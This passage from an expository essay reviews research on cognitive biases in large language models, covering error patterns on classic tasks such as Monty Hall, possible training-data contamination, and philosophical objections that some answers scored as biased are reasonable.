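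Language models can make different mistakes from the ones people usually make. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 12 classic tasks, ten times each, and separated the usual human mistakes from all others. Human-like mistakes made up 37 percent of Claude 2's wrong answers and a smaller share of every other model's. GPT-4 was wrong in 19 percent of its answers but made the usual human mistake in only 4 percent of them all.

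One of the tasks was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning, but most people stay. One Llama 2 model reasoned that staying would lose and switching would win, then concluded that it made no difference. A study that counted only errors would record this as bias. The models often gave different answers to the same question, so a bias could appear in one run and not in another.

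The same study found signs of contamination. For three of the tasks, the researchers also used versions that explain more and are therefore easier for people. Most models did better on the easier version of only one task and tended to do better on the classic versions of the other two. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the classic versions were in the models' training data. Several models identified the Monty Hall problem by name, but doing so did not ensure a correct answer.

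Describing a bias to a model can also strengthen the bias. Bini and colleagues told models to act as rational investors and, in one condition, added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. The summary lowered the share of rational answers to three prospect theory questions by 29 percentage points. This resembles Yechiam and Tarabeih's result, in which models imitated the loss aversion described in text.

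Finally, the "biased" answer may be reasonable. *CogBias* includes an example from Malberg and colleagues' tests in which the model estimates how likely a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products is to succeed. The treatment prompt adds that another company recently launched a similar line and gained market share. The test counts a higher estimate as bias, but the other company's success is relevant evidence.

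One of Knipper and colleagues' examples of representativeness has a similar fault. An electrician and a therapist are in a room, one in overalls and the other in dress clothes, and the supposedly unbiased answer is that either could be the therapist. But even if therapists were only twice as likely as electricians to wear dress clothes, and electricians only twice as likely as therapists to wear overalls, the odds that the person in dress clothes is the therapist would be 2 × 2, or 4 to 1. Their example of prospect theory counts it as biased to prefer 100 coins for certain to a gamble worth 150 on average, but that preference is merely cautious.

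The philosopher David Thorstad makes the general case for such objections in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). He starts from bounded rationality, the study of how agents with limited time and information should reason. Some researchers in that tradition think psychologists are too quick to see bias in people, and Thorstad argues that some claims of bias in models are also too hasty. He defends three behaviours that others have called biases: using background knowledge in conditional reasoning, an alleged availability bias in extracting drug interactions from text, and anchoring on examples when writing code.

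Thorstad does accept, however, that models show framing effects in the disease problem and that these effects are undesirable. His distinction complicates the comparison of classes because it casts doubt on the scores in both. If a model is right to use another company's success or a person's clothes as evidence, its scores for availability and representativeness overstate how many language-based biases it has. Its score for prospect theory likewise overstates how much it shares a body-based bias with people if it is merely cautious about a gamble.
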